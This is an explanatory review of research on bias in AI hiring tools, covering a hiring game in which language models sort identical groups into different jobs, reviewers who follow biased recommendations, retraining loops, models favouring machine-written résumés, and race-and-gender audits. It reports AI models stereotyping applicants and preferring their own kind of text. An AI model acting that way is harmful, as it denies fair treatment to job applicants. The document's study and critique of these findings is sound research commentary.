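Fair random assignment scores 0.25 rather than zero because ten random hires rarely split evenly. People who played the game scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation.

The index measures how far a model sorts groups into different kinds of job, so it does not detect whether the model excludes a group from hiring. A model that hired only Tufa applicants would score zero, because its Tufa hires would be spread over every kind of job.

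### How one failure steers later choices

A simple rule shows how sorting can start from nothing. Suppose a decision-maker estimates each group's chance of success in a job category as

(successes + 1) ÷ (tries + 2)

and always picks the group with the highest estimate. An untried group gets 1/2. The first opening for a doctor goes to an Aima applicant, who happens to fail, and the Aima estimate drops to 1/3. The next such opening goes to a Tufa applicant, who succeeds, and the Tufa estimate rises to 2/3. From then on, Tufa applicants usually get these jobs. Even two successes followed by a failure leave them at 3/5, still ahead of the untried groups. The Aima estimate stays at 1/3 because no further Aima doctor gets the chance to raise it.

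The models also moved the rejected group into other jobs. In an example that Tech Brew describes, after a doctor failed, a model stopped choosing members of that doctor's group for the job and recommended them as janitors instead. Janitors also succeed nine times in ten, so the model's record soon seemed to confirm the choice.

The rule can also lead to stereotyping without an early failure, because if the first doctor succeeds, it keeps choosing that doctor's group and never tries the others. Since everyone is equally likely to succeed, every strategy earns an average of 36 points out of 40, so stereotyping doesn't lower the model's average score.

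The explanation comes from research on people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued that people can come to see differences between identical groups if they settle too early on choices that have worked.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which the groups did differ, each with a 90 per cent chance of success in its best category and a 75 per cent chance in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

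Wu and colleagues blame the models' failure to explore, but the game also provides very little data to learn from. If the 80 rounds are spread evenly over the 16 combinations of group and category, each combination gets five tries. A group with a 75 per cent chance of success would still have a 24 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. A player that explored carefully would do somewhat better than the models, but not reliably well.

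### Did the models bring these associations with them?

Wu and colleagues found that each group's mix of jobs varied widely from run to run. A group that mostly became doctors in one run could mostly become janitors in the next. This suggests that the pattern came from luck early in the game rather than from an association the model already had. If the model had linked "Tufa" with doctors before the game began, perhaps because the name sounds like a word in its training text, that group should have gotten the same jobs in every run.

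They also tested five models without any history. Each model filled a single vacancy and then started over, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. The index values for the combined choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which the researchers compare with 0.25 for random assignment.

That comparison is too lenient because chance unevenness shrinks as the number of choices grows. With 400 random choices divided evenly among the groups, the score would be only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.19 when they answered without reasoning first, so some models may have had weak leanings at the start. Leanings this small cannot account for scores above 1 and would not explain why the assignments changed between runs.

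Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted applicants heavily by group, with scores of 1.21 to 1.52, but the assignments varied much less between runs. The models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes. New biases may therefore be less likely to form about real groups, although the choice of stereotyped jobs made an inherited pattern especially likely.

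### Why larger models did worse

Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones, although they do better on standard bias tests that present one question at a time. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because more capable models make more use of past outcomes. A weak model that makes less use of them will choose more randomly, which is fair in this game, so a small model's low score for sorting doesn't show that it reasons more fairly.

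The sorting decreased when every applicant had only a 10 per cent chance of success, because the models had to keep trying other groups. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly but 0.31 when it reasoned first. The improvement partly disappeared under more plausible conditions, where success rates ranged from 6 to 87 per cent depending on the job. GPT-4o, the fairest model at 10 per cent, scored 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without it under these conditions.

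More information about each person also helped. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding age lowered the index by an average of 0.43, adding education by 0.59 and adding both by 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones, since adding hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered the index by only 0.42. But tattoo shape alone lowered it by 0.44, about as much as age did, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model any detail other than ethnicity to sort by.

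Asking for fairness had much less effect than paying for variety. Instructions to be fair, or a statement that the city valued diversity, sometimes reduced the sorting but not nearly as much as a bonus for each hire equal to

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that job category)

With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini scored below both the random baseline and people playing for the same bonus. The size of the bonus explains these low scores. Filling ten openings in one category from a single group earns a total bonus of about 2.9 points, while dividing them as evenly as possible among the four groups earns about 6.7. Expected success is 9 points either way, so the even split earns more overall.

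When Wu and colleagues tested the remedy in a case where groups really did suit different jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. Outside a game, basing the payment for a hire on the applicant's ethnic group would also be a form of disparate treatment.

### How close is the game to real hiring?

As in real hiring, a model playing the game never learns how the applicants it passed over would have done. The game is otherwise much simpler, because the model must choose using only group labels, without the résumés that real applicants provide. The results with age and education suggest that résumés would weaken the effect, though Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 when given those details.

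Feedback is also much slower in a workplace. An employer may need months to find out whether somebody is good at a job, and the answer is rarely a clear yes or no. The delay could help, because the employer would fill many posts before the first results arrived and so would have tried a wider range of people. But a small firm might never collect enough results to correct a bad start.

An assistant with memory is more likely to learn from feedback that arrives quickly, such as the recruiter's reactions. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) evaluates hiring assistants over a 15-day sequence of recruiting work. It measures how well they infer which of a recruiter's requirements are strict and which are flexible, but it does not measure job performance. Such an assistant could pick up a recruiter's prejudices as easily as any other preference. That would be ordinary copying, though the bias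 would come from one user rather than the training data.

If biases like those in the game form at work, ordinary audits could easily miss them. The direction of the bias depends on early luck, so one employer's assistant might avoid Aima doctors while another's avoids Tufa doctors. These biases could cancel out in figures pooled across employers. If many employers shared one assistant's memory, the same early accident could lead all of them to reject the same people.

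### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

Employers often keep a person in the process to catch a tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants in the United States, who screened candidates for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were similarly qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student or heritage groups signalled race, and all the candidates were men.

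The recommendations came from a simulated tool whose bias the researchers controlled. The moderate version copied racial preferences that they had measured in three embedding models, or reversed them. The severe version recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other. Participants who chose three qualified people had to favour one side by two to one. This is how often they favoured the white candidates:

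| The tool's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each side | 49% | 54% |
| Favour white candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favour them about one-quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Never favour white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without a biased tool, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. When it was severely biased, they went against it in only about 9 to 15 per cent of scenarios. They followed the tool whichever direction its bias ran, including against the usual stereotypes.

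These percentages overstate the effect on individual candidates, because even a participant who followed the tool completely had to choose at least one person it had not recommended. A 90 per cent preference for white candidates means about 95 per cent of them and 55 per cent of the others got interviews, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for moderate bias in high-status jobs is 0.71, and both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold.

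The experiment made it easy to follow the tool because the four main candidates were equally suitable, so taking its advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. Reviewers might overrule it more often if it recommended somebody visibly worse. Each participant also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, which was too few to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

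Not all the participants were careful, either. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original 2,300 scenarios, and the researchers excluded those choices. Professional recruiters might read more closely, but they might also have less time. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

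Distrust of the tool protected participants from some biased recommendations more than others. Those who called its recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when it showed severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but their choices shifted by 49 points on average when equally severe bias ran against the stereotypes. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Wilson and colleagues also report that some participants made less stereotyped choices if they first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. The main reported result is a 13 per cent increase in choosing candidates who went against stereotypes. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the direct comparisons was significant, and people's scores on the test did not predict their decisions. The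 finding needs further research before it could justify making recruiters take the test.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about human judgment, from a working recruitment platform. It compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and more deliberation led to fairer results. These findings are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because recruiters who search independently form a view before seeing any recommendation, while Wilson's participants saw the tool's choices alongside the résumés. The studies also examined different biases, gender on the platform and race in the experiment.

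Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring human review fall short because people cannot adequately spot and correct the AI's bias. Its experiment supports this for reviewers who see the AI's recommendations before making their own choices. Reviewers might do better if they recorded their choices before seeing the recommendations, which the same experimental design could test.

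### When a tool's choices become training data

If an employer hires the people its tool prefers and later trains a new tool on those employees' records, the first tool's bias becomes part of the second tool's training data. Human review does little to interrupt this loop if the reviewers mostly agree with the tool.

Repetition alone doesn't make a bias grow. If a model reproduces a 70–30 split exactly and is then trained on its own output, the split stays near 70–30, apart from random drift. The split widens only if something in each round exaggerates it, such as a sampling temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.9, a model that has learned a 70 per cent share produces about 72 per cent. If each new model learns only from the previous model's text and generates at the same temperature, the share reaches about 81 per cent after five rounds and 92 after ten. If half of each round's training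 text came from the original human source, the share in the training text would level off at about 72 per cent.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, simulated such a loop with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 of the real biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, they then had the model write new biographies at temperature 0.9 and trained on those. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies or wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. Depending on the run, each round's training started either from the previous round's model or from the same earlier model.

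The researchers measured bias with real biographies the model had not trained on. For each occupation, they compared how often the model correctly identified men and women in that occupation, then combined the differences into one score, where zero means no difference.

| Training method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
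| Same model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted model, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Bias rose in the first round under every method, before the model's general knowledge had declined much. In the runs that continued from real openings without restarting, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so existing associations grew stronger. Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern fairness collapse, after model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on their own output lose quality and variety.

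The claim of a consistent rise is too strong. With three examples and no restart, the score ended almost where it began. By then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, so it may have lost some of its bias along with its abilities. The scores also jump by several points between rounds. In the runs where the main score rose most, the score on CrowS-Pairs, a second test of gender stereotypes, fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent.

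The loop was harsher than ordinary training in that each round discarded the earlier biographies. Proskurina and colleagues cite work showing that keeping enough human text can prevent or weaken model collapse, and they note that larger models and filtered text could give different results. They showed that a retraining loop can increase gender bias, but they did not observe this in a commercial model or a hiring tool. Doing so would require records from several generations of the same product.

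### Models that prefer model-written résumés

Model-written text can also affect hiring without retraining, because applicants already use language models to write résumés and employers may use the same models to judge them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had models write a new summary section for each from the rest of the résumé. A model then compared the original summary with its own and chose which was stronger.

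The measure of bias is the chance that the model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other:

bias = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

After statistical controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, the five larger models scored between 67 and 82 per cent. A score of 82 per cent means that a model chooses its own text 91 times out of 100, about ten times as often as the human version, although the paper describes such scores as how much "more likely" a model is to choose its own text. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest did not favour its own text.

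Quality is hard to separate from style here, because models may write clearer summaries and measurements of text cannot capture everything that makes a summary better. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 chose their own summaries even where the judges preferred the original, but only three people judged each type of comparison.

The term "self-preference" fits the results less well when both summaries come from models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of two other models, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When human judgments were used as the standard of quality, none of the three models had a statistically clear preference for itself over another model. The evidence that models prefer machine-written summaries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each model prefers its own.

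Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool included five candidates twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screening model. These ten entries competed for four places. The versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real pools would not include every applicant twice, and the differences between real applicants might matter more than the style of a summary.

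This preference becomes a bias against a race or gender only if groups differ in how they use writing tools, which the study did not measure. Models also introduce differences when they write men's and women's résumés, and a screener that favours model-written text could pass those differences on. The successful résumés could then enter the next training set.

Telling the screening model to ignore who wrote each summary reduced the bias from 79 to 30 per cent for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote between the main model and two very small models reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30 per cent. Much of that improvement may come from adding noise, because replacing the small models' votes with two coin tosses would cut the bias from 82 to 41 per cent. The coin tosses would also weaken the main model's sound judgments.

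## What audits find for race and gender combined

Most of the results so far compare Black applicants with white ones, or women with men. An employer or a model can show no gap in either comparison and still turn away one combined group, such as Black women. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) traced this problem through American employment cases and named it intersectionality.

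### Five women against General Motors

General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. It laid off staff by seniority in a later recession, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five of them sued, arguing that the seniority rule perpetuated the effects of the earlier exclusion.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal district court rejected their claim. It found no past sex discrimination that the rule could carry forward, because the company had employed women before 1964, though these women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. When they objected that theirs was not purely a race claim, the court replied that they could sue over race or sex, "but not a combination of both", and that recognising combined groups would open a Pandora's box.

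Crenshaw argues that this reasoning makes white women's experience the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's experience the standard for race discrimination, so the law protects Black women only when an employer treats them as it treats one of those groups. She also notes that courts did not raise the same objection to white men's "reverse discrimination" claims, which also combine race and sex. Not all courts at the time agreed with *DeGraffenreid*. In 1980, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that the law protects Black women from discrimination based on race and sex together.

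### The interaction as a difference of differences

Invented figures for one employer show how separate tests can miss the problem:

| | Applicants | Callbacks | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Black men | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| White women | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| White men | 600 | 54 | 9% |

The employer called back 10 per cent of Black applicants (40 of 400) and 10 per cent of white applicants (90 of 900). The rates were the same for women (40 of 400) and men (90 of 900). The impact ratio is therefore 1.00 for both race and sex, yet Black women were called back at a third of the rate of Black men or white women.

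The interaction measures what the separate comparisons leave out:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

Here, the gender gap among Black applicants minus the gender gap among white applicants is (4 − 12) − (12 − 9) = −11 percentage points. Being a woman lowers a Black applicant's rate by 8 points and raises a white applicant's by 3. Subtracting the racial gap among men from the racial gap among women gives the same −11 points, because the terms are the same in a different order.

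Intersectional bias is the part of a group's outcome that adding the separate race and gender penalties cannot predict. A group can do worst without any such interaction. If the rates were 12 per cent for white men, 9 for white women, 8 for Black men and 5 for Black women, the interaction would be zero, because the 3-point gender penalty and the 4-point race penalty add up to the 7-point gap between Black women and white men.

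The interaction between race and gender is hard to measure. With equal numbers in all four groups, its random error is twice that of the overall racial gap, so measuring it with equal precision takes four times as many applications. Crenshaw describes a legal version of this difficulty in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. The court did not let the plaintiff, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and the court found no disparate impact. Researchers who audit a model can avoid the problem of small samples by generating as many résumés as they need.

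### Three embedding models and Black men's names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, audited three embedding models built on Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They gave each résumé one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. The main tests used 80 of the first names, 20 for each combination of race and gender, and the other 40 served as a check.

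Each model ranked the résumés by similarity to the job description, and the top 10 per cent counted as selected. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, the researchers then tested whether the selected résumés were evenly split between groups. White names were significantly favoured in 85.1 per cent of these tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names were favoured in 51.9 per cent and women's names in 11.1 per cent.

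(The figure of 8.6 per cent cannot be right for 27 tests, since two would be 7.4 per cent and three 11.1. Black names won only among managers and secondary school teachers, and only with one model, so the count was probably two.)

These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they do not mean that 85 per cent of the selected applicants were white, or that a white applicant was chosen over an identical Black one 85 times in 100. The test for managers, for example, covered 112 résumés with 80 names each and 92 job descriptions, which produced about 82,000 selections. If white names made up 50.4 per cent of those selections, the test would count as favouring white names, though the selection rates would be only 10.08 per cent for white names and 9.92 per cent for Black names. A model with gaps that small in every occupation would favour white names in 100 per cent of tests. *Linguistic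 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the result as 85 per cent of "comparisons", which is easy to misread because the study made over three million comparisons between documents.

The tests of combined groups produced the study's most lopsided result:

| Comparison | Tests won by the first group | Tests won by the second group | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
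| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

The models never favoured Black men's names over white men's, and they favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 18 of the 27 tests. A comparison by gender alone misses this pattern, because men's names were favoured overall in 14 of the tests. At least five combinations of model and occupation so favoured men in general but Black women over Black men. A company that checked only for gender bias would conclude that these tools put women at a disadvantage, and might correct them in a way that hurt Black men further.

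The result for race depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used white names about as common as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 14 tests and white names in six. They reran only the separate race and gender tests this way, so nobody knows whether the models would still have favored white men in all 27 tests.

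Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* suggests that tests of open models could approximate the behaviour of commercial hiring systems. This is most plausible for a vendor that ranks whole résumés by raw similarity. A vendor that removes names first, or combines the similarity score with other measures, could get very different results.

### Five chat models and a score out of 100

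In the largest audit of combined groups, An, Huang and colleagues had chat models score résumés. The 2024 version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, tested only GPT-3.5. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b.

The researchers downloaded 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They built about 361,000 fictitious résumés from work histories, education and skills drawn at random from the real ones, then assigned names at random in four equal groups. The groups therefore match on average, not pair by pair as in a correspondence audit. Each model scored every résumé from 0 to 100.

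After adjustment for the contents of the résumés, GPT-3.5's scores differed from those for white men as follows:

| | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

If the effects for Black men and white women added together, Black women would score 0.080 below white men. They scored 0.379 above, so the interaction between race and gender is 0.459, about as large as the model's average preference for women (0.452).

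Testing for race alone would have shown almost no difference. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white candidates on average, because Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men while Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women. Grouping everyone who was female or Black would have been even more misleading, since that group outscored white men by about 0.1 points.

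GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average loss can reflect larger drops for a few candidates. An average loss of 0.303 points out of 100 would result if about six in every 100 Black men dropped by five points. Some of those drops would turn an interview into a rejection.

An and colleagues calculated the effect at several cut-offs. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35 per cent of all candidates reached, the differences in the table imply pass rates of about 36.3 per cent for Black women, 36.0 for white women, 34.6 for white men and 33.2 for Black men. In a pool of 1,000 Black men, about 14 fewer would pass than in a similar pool of white men. The impact ratio for Black men is about 0.91, so the tool would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule even if the employer tested combined groups.

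VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) applies these differences to the US labour force and estimates that, if employers used the tools for entry-level jobs alone, the biases could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men. These figures compare each group with white men. They are not forecasts of jobs gained or lost, because if the number of jobs stayed the same, roughly a million women could not gain jobs while only 150,000 men lost them.

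The GPT-3.5 results held up in several checks. Women scored higher in jobs with many women and in jobs with few, and Black men scored lower whatever the share of Black workers. Adding a real job advertisement, with or without an equal opportunity statement, did not change the pattern. The preference for women was stronger, and the penalty for Black men weaker, for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers link this to state politics, but five states are too few to separate politics from the states' other differences.

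The preference for women also seems more general than the penalty for Black men. According to VoxDev, all five models scored women higher, but only "most" scored Black men lower than white men. However, the same article later describes both patterns as consistent across all five. The abstract of the published paper, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues), refers to "many models" and puts the differences in hiring chances at roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

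The audit can't show whether the lower score for Black men is a penalty, because every résumé in it had a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that the effect of adding a name varied by model. One version of Claude scored the finance and human resources résumés higher when they had a Black, Hispanic or white name. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant's résumé lower with any of the three. A model could therefore rank Black men last even if adding their names raises scores, as long as it raises them less than adding other names does.

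### Newer models and stated race

Current evidence does not show that every model disadvantages Black men. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 assistants, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. They generated résumés for 177 occupations and made eight versions of each, covering every combination of gender, race and disability. Each model then made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair always differed in qualifications, which let the researchers estimate how much weight the model gave to each qualification and each characteristic.

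Every assistant favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The average weights imply that, with equal qualifications, a woman would beat a man of the same race about 53 times in 100, and a Black candidate would beat a white one of the same gender about 52 times. The interaction between being female and being Black was not statistically significant in either the assistants or the base models. The effects therefore roughly add up, so white men rank last, and a Black woman would beat a white man about 55 times in 100.

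The assistants alone made more than a million choices, so a large average interaction between race and gender would have been hard to miss. But some of the 20 assistants could favour Black men less than Black women while others do the opposite, and the average would not show it. Each résumé also stated race and gender in a block of personal details, whereas other audits used names. Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect suggests that this difference matters, because the models they tested showed less prejudice when race was explicit.

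The study also compares base models with the assistants built from them, which Gao and colleagues' audit did not do. In ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent and the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent. This is good evidence that post-training produces most of the advantage for both groups in these models. But base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent. Relative to qualifications, race and gender counted only about 10 to 50 per cent more after post-training than before.

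Post-training changed the female advantage more in better-paid occupations, but its effect was otherwise fairly uniform. This supports the idea that post-training mainly shifts how much a model favors women overall, rather than which jobs it favors them for.

A preference for women in selection does not guarantee better treatment later. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Most of the models were older than the study, and they included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, and men also received higher estimates within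 every racial group.

Much of the gap came from wording. The women's versions used phrases such as "people manager" and the men's versions used phrases such as "technical lead", to imitate how people often describe women and men. The researchers separated the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés with white and Black names. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. Three of the four models in this experiment gave higher estimates for a male name, title and pronouns alone in the role of ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the senior role.

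Keita and colleagues found that women were behind men on pay in every group, whereas in An and colleagues' scores, white men were behind women of both races. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, so women can come out ahead on one question and behind on another even with the same model. In Keita and colleagues' study, the racial gaps varied more from model to model than the gender gaps did. The racial comparisons are also harder to interpret, because each group's résumés mentioned different organisations and some mentioned a second language.

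### Do models treat combined groups as employers do?

Wilson and Caliskan conclude that their models repeat real discrimination, in which Black men do worse than Black women, white men and white women. They cite a 2003 experiment by the sociologist Devah Pager, but she sent only men to apply for jobs, so it could not compare Black men with Black women. VoxDev, by contrast, describes the chat models' biases as markedly different from those of human employers.

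The two large American correspondence audits allow a more direct check. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back 9.89 per cent of white women, 6.63 per cent of Black women, 8.87 per cent of white men and 5.83 per cent of Black men. Kline and colleagues' average racial gap, which was wider among women, works out at about 2.8 points for women and 1.4 for men. GPT-3.5's results at a cut-off of 80 are in the same units:

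| | Black men compared with white men | Black women compared with white women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2001–02 | −3.04 points | −3.26 points | −0.22 points |
| Large employers, 2022 study | about −1.4 | about −2.8 | about −1.4 |
| GPT-3.5, cut-off of 80 | −1.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |

GPT-3.5 is biased against Black men about as much as large employers are. Its pattern differs from human bias in its treatment of Black women, who lose at least as much as Black men in both human experiments but score slightly higher than white women with GPT-3.5.

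The match for men is weak evidence because the pass rates and the jobs differ. The human evidence on the interaction is also limited, despite the number of applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent only 1,124 résumés with men's names, and used women's names for nearly all the clerical and administrative jobs. Their estimate of −0.22 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the interaction could be large in either direction. The larger experiment is much more informative. If its applications were independent, the margin of error would be a little over 1 point, and an interaction as positive as GPT-3.5's would be very unlikely among those employers.

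The embedding models favoured white applicants more often than Black ones among both men and women, as employers do. The models did so more consistently among men, while the racial gap at large employers was wider among women. The newer assistants in Wang and colleagues' study favoured Black applicants of both genders instead. The study's human benchmark, a review of correspondence experiments in several countries, reports race and gender only separately, so it cannot show how employers treat Black women.

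Models may single out Black men because they learn from text about people, and employers' decisions are only a small part of that text. VoxDev suggests that models have absorbed stereotypes specific to Black men. Such stereotypes, including the association with crime, are common in news and fiction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* connects the finding to the "gendered race prototype" hypothesis, which holds that people picture certain races as more male or more female. If writers picture the typical Black person as a man, their hostile descriptions of Black people will mostly be about men, and a model trained on those descriptions would penalize Black men's names.

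This could explain why Black women don't face the penalty, but not why GPT-3.5 scored them above white women. VoxDev also proposes that developers overcorrected for some biases in post-training. But a correction that favoured women and Black candidates separately would have helped Black men too. For this explanation to work, the correction must have been stronger for Black women, or too weak to cancel what the model had learned about Black men. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it could separate these explanations, but none of the name-based audits of combined groups did this.

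## Disputes over measuring combined race and gender bias

Two large audits of GPT-3.5 found gender bias in opposite directions. An and colleagues found that the model scored women 0.452 points higher than men on a scale from 0 to 100. Gao and colleagues found that it approved men at a rate 1.92 percentage points higher than women. Any figure for Black women or Black men is hard to trust while these results conflict.

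A reporting error is unlikely. In Gao and colleagues' 48,048 pairs, the model approved only the man in 1,750 and only the woman in 827, and (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048 gives the reported 1.92 per cent. An and colleagues' average scores and pass rates are also consistent with each other.

### Two ways of asking GPT-3.5

A third audit, by Gaebler and colleagues, also found higher scores for women. The three designs have little in common:

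| | An and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Score from 0 to 100 | "Yes" or "no" | Written summary, then ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Information about the job | Job title | Firm, title, place and date | Description of the requirements |
| Applications | Real work histories recombined at random | Matched pairs | Real applications with altered names |
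| Jobs | 20 entry-level jobs | Entry-level jobs at large firms | Schoolteaching |
| GPT-3.5 favoured | Women | Men | Women |

The studies may also have used different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues used version 0125, while Gao and colleagues give only the general name, which OpenAI has used for several versions. But results might disagree even when the version is the same. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies that both used version 0613 and reached different results. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find bias by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

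The mix of jobs is a less likely cause, because An and colleagues found that women scored higher both in the jobs with the most women and in those with the fewest.

A better candidate is how easy it was to pass. GPT-3.5 said "yes" to 91 per cent of Gao and colleagues' candidates, so their test mostly shows whom the model puts in the bottom tenth. A group can have the higher average and still be more common at the bottom. In this invented example, a model scores 100 men and 100 women:

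| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 35 | 45 |
| 75 | 57 | 45 |
| 50 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 76.5 | 77.0 |

A cut-off of 80 passes more women than men (45 to 35), but a cut-off of 60 passes slightly more men than women (92 to 90). The data from An and colleagues could show whether a similar reversal happened. If it did, a cut-off low enough to pass about 91 per cent of their candidates should favour men.

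Gaebler and colleagues' results for real applicants show that the choice of cut-off can reverse a gap between groups. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5 to Black and Hispanic teachers more often than to white teachers. With a cut-off of 4, white teachers passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates are imprecise, and the groups may have differed in qualifications.

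The type of question could also matter, since the models Rozado tested clearly preferred women when choosing between two candidates but barely did so when scoring them separately. To settle this, researchers would have to give one dated version of GPT-3.5 the same résumés twice, asking once for a score and once for a decision. Until then, each audit's result applies only to the type of question it used, and neither supports a general claim that GPT-3.5 prefers men or women.

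### Four groups behind two averages

Gao and colleagues created candidates of all four kinds (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) for each posting. But they published only the average racial gap and the average gender gap, which are compatible with very different treatment of the four groups. All three patterns below are invented, and all three give an approval rate of 91 per cent, a racial gap of 2.1 points and a gender gap of 1.9 points, as GPT-3.5-turbo did:

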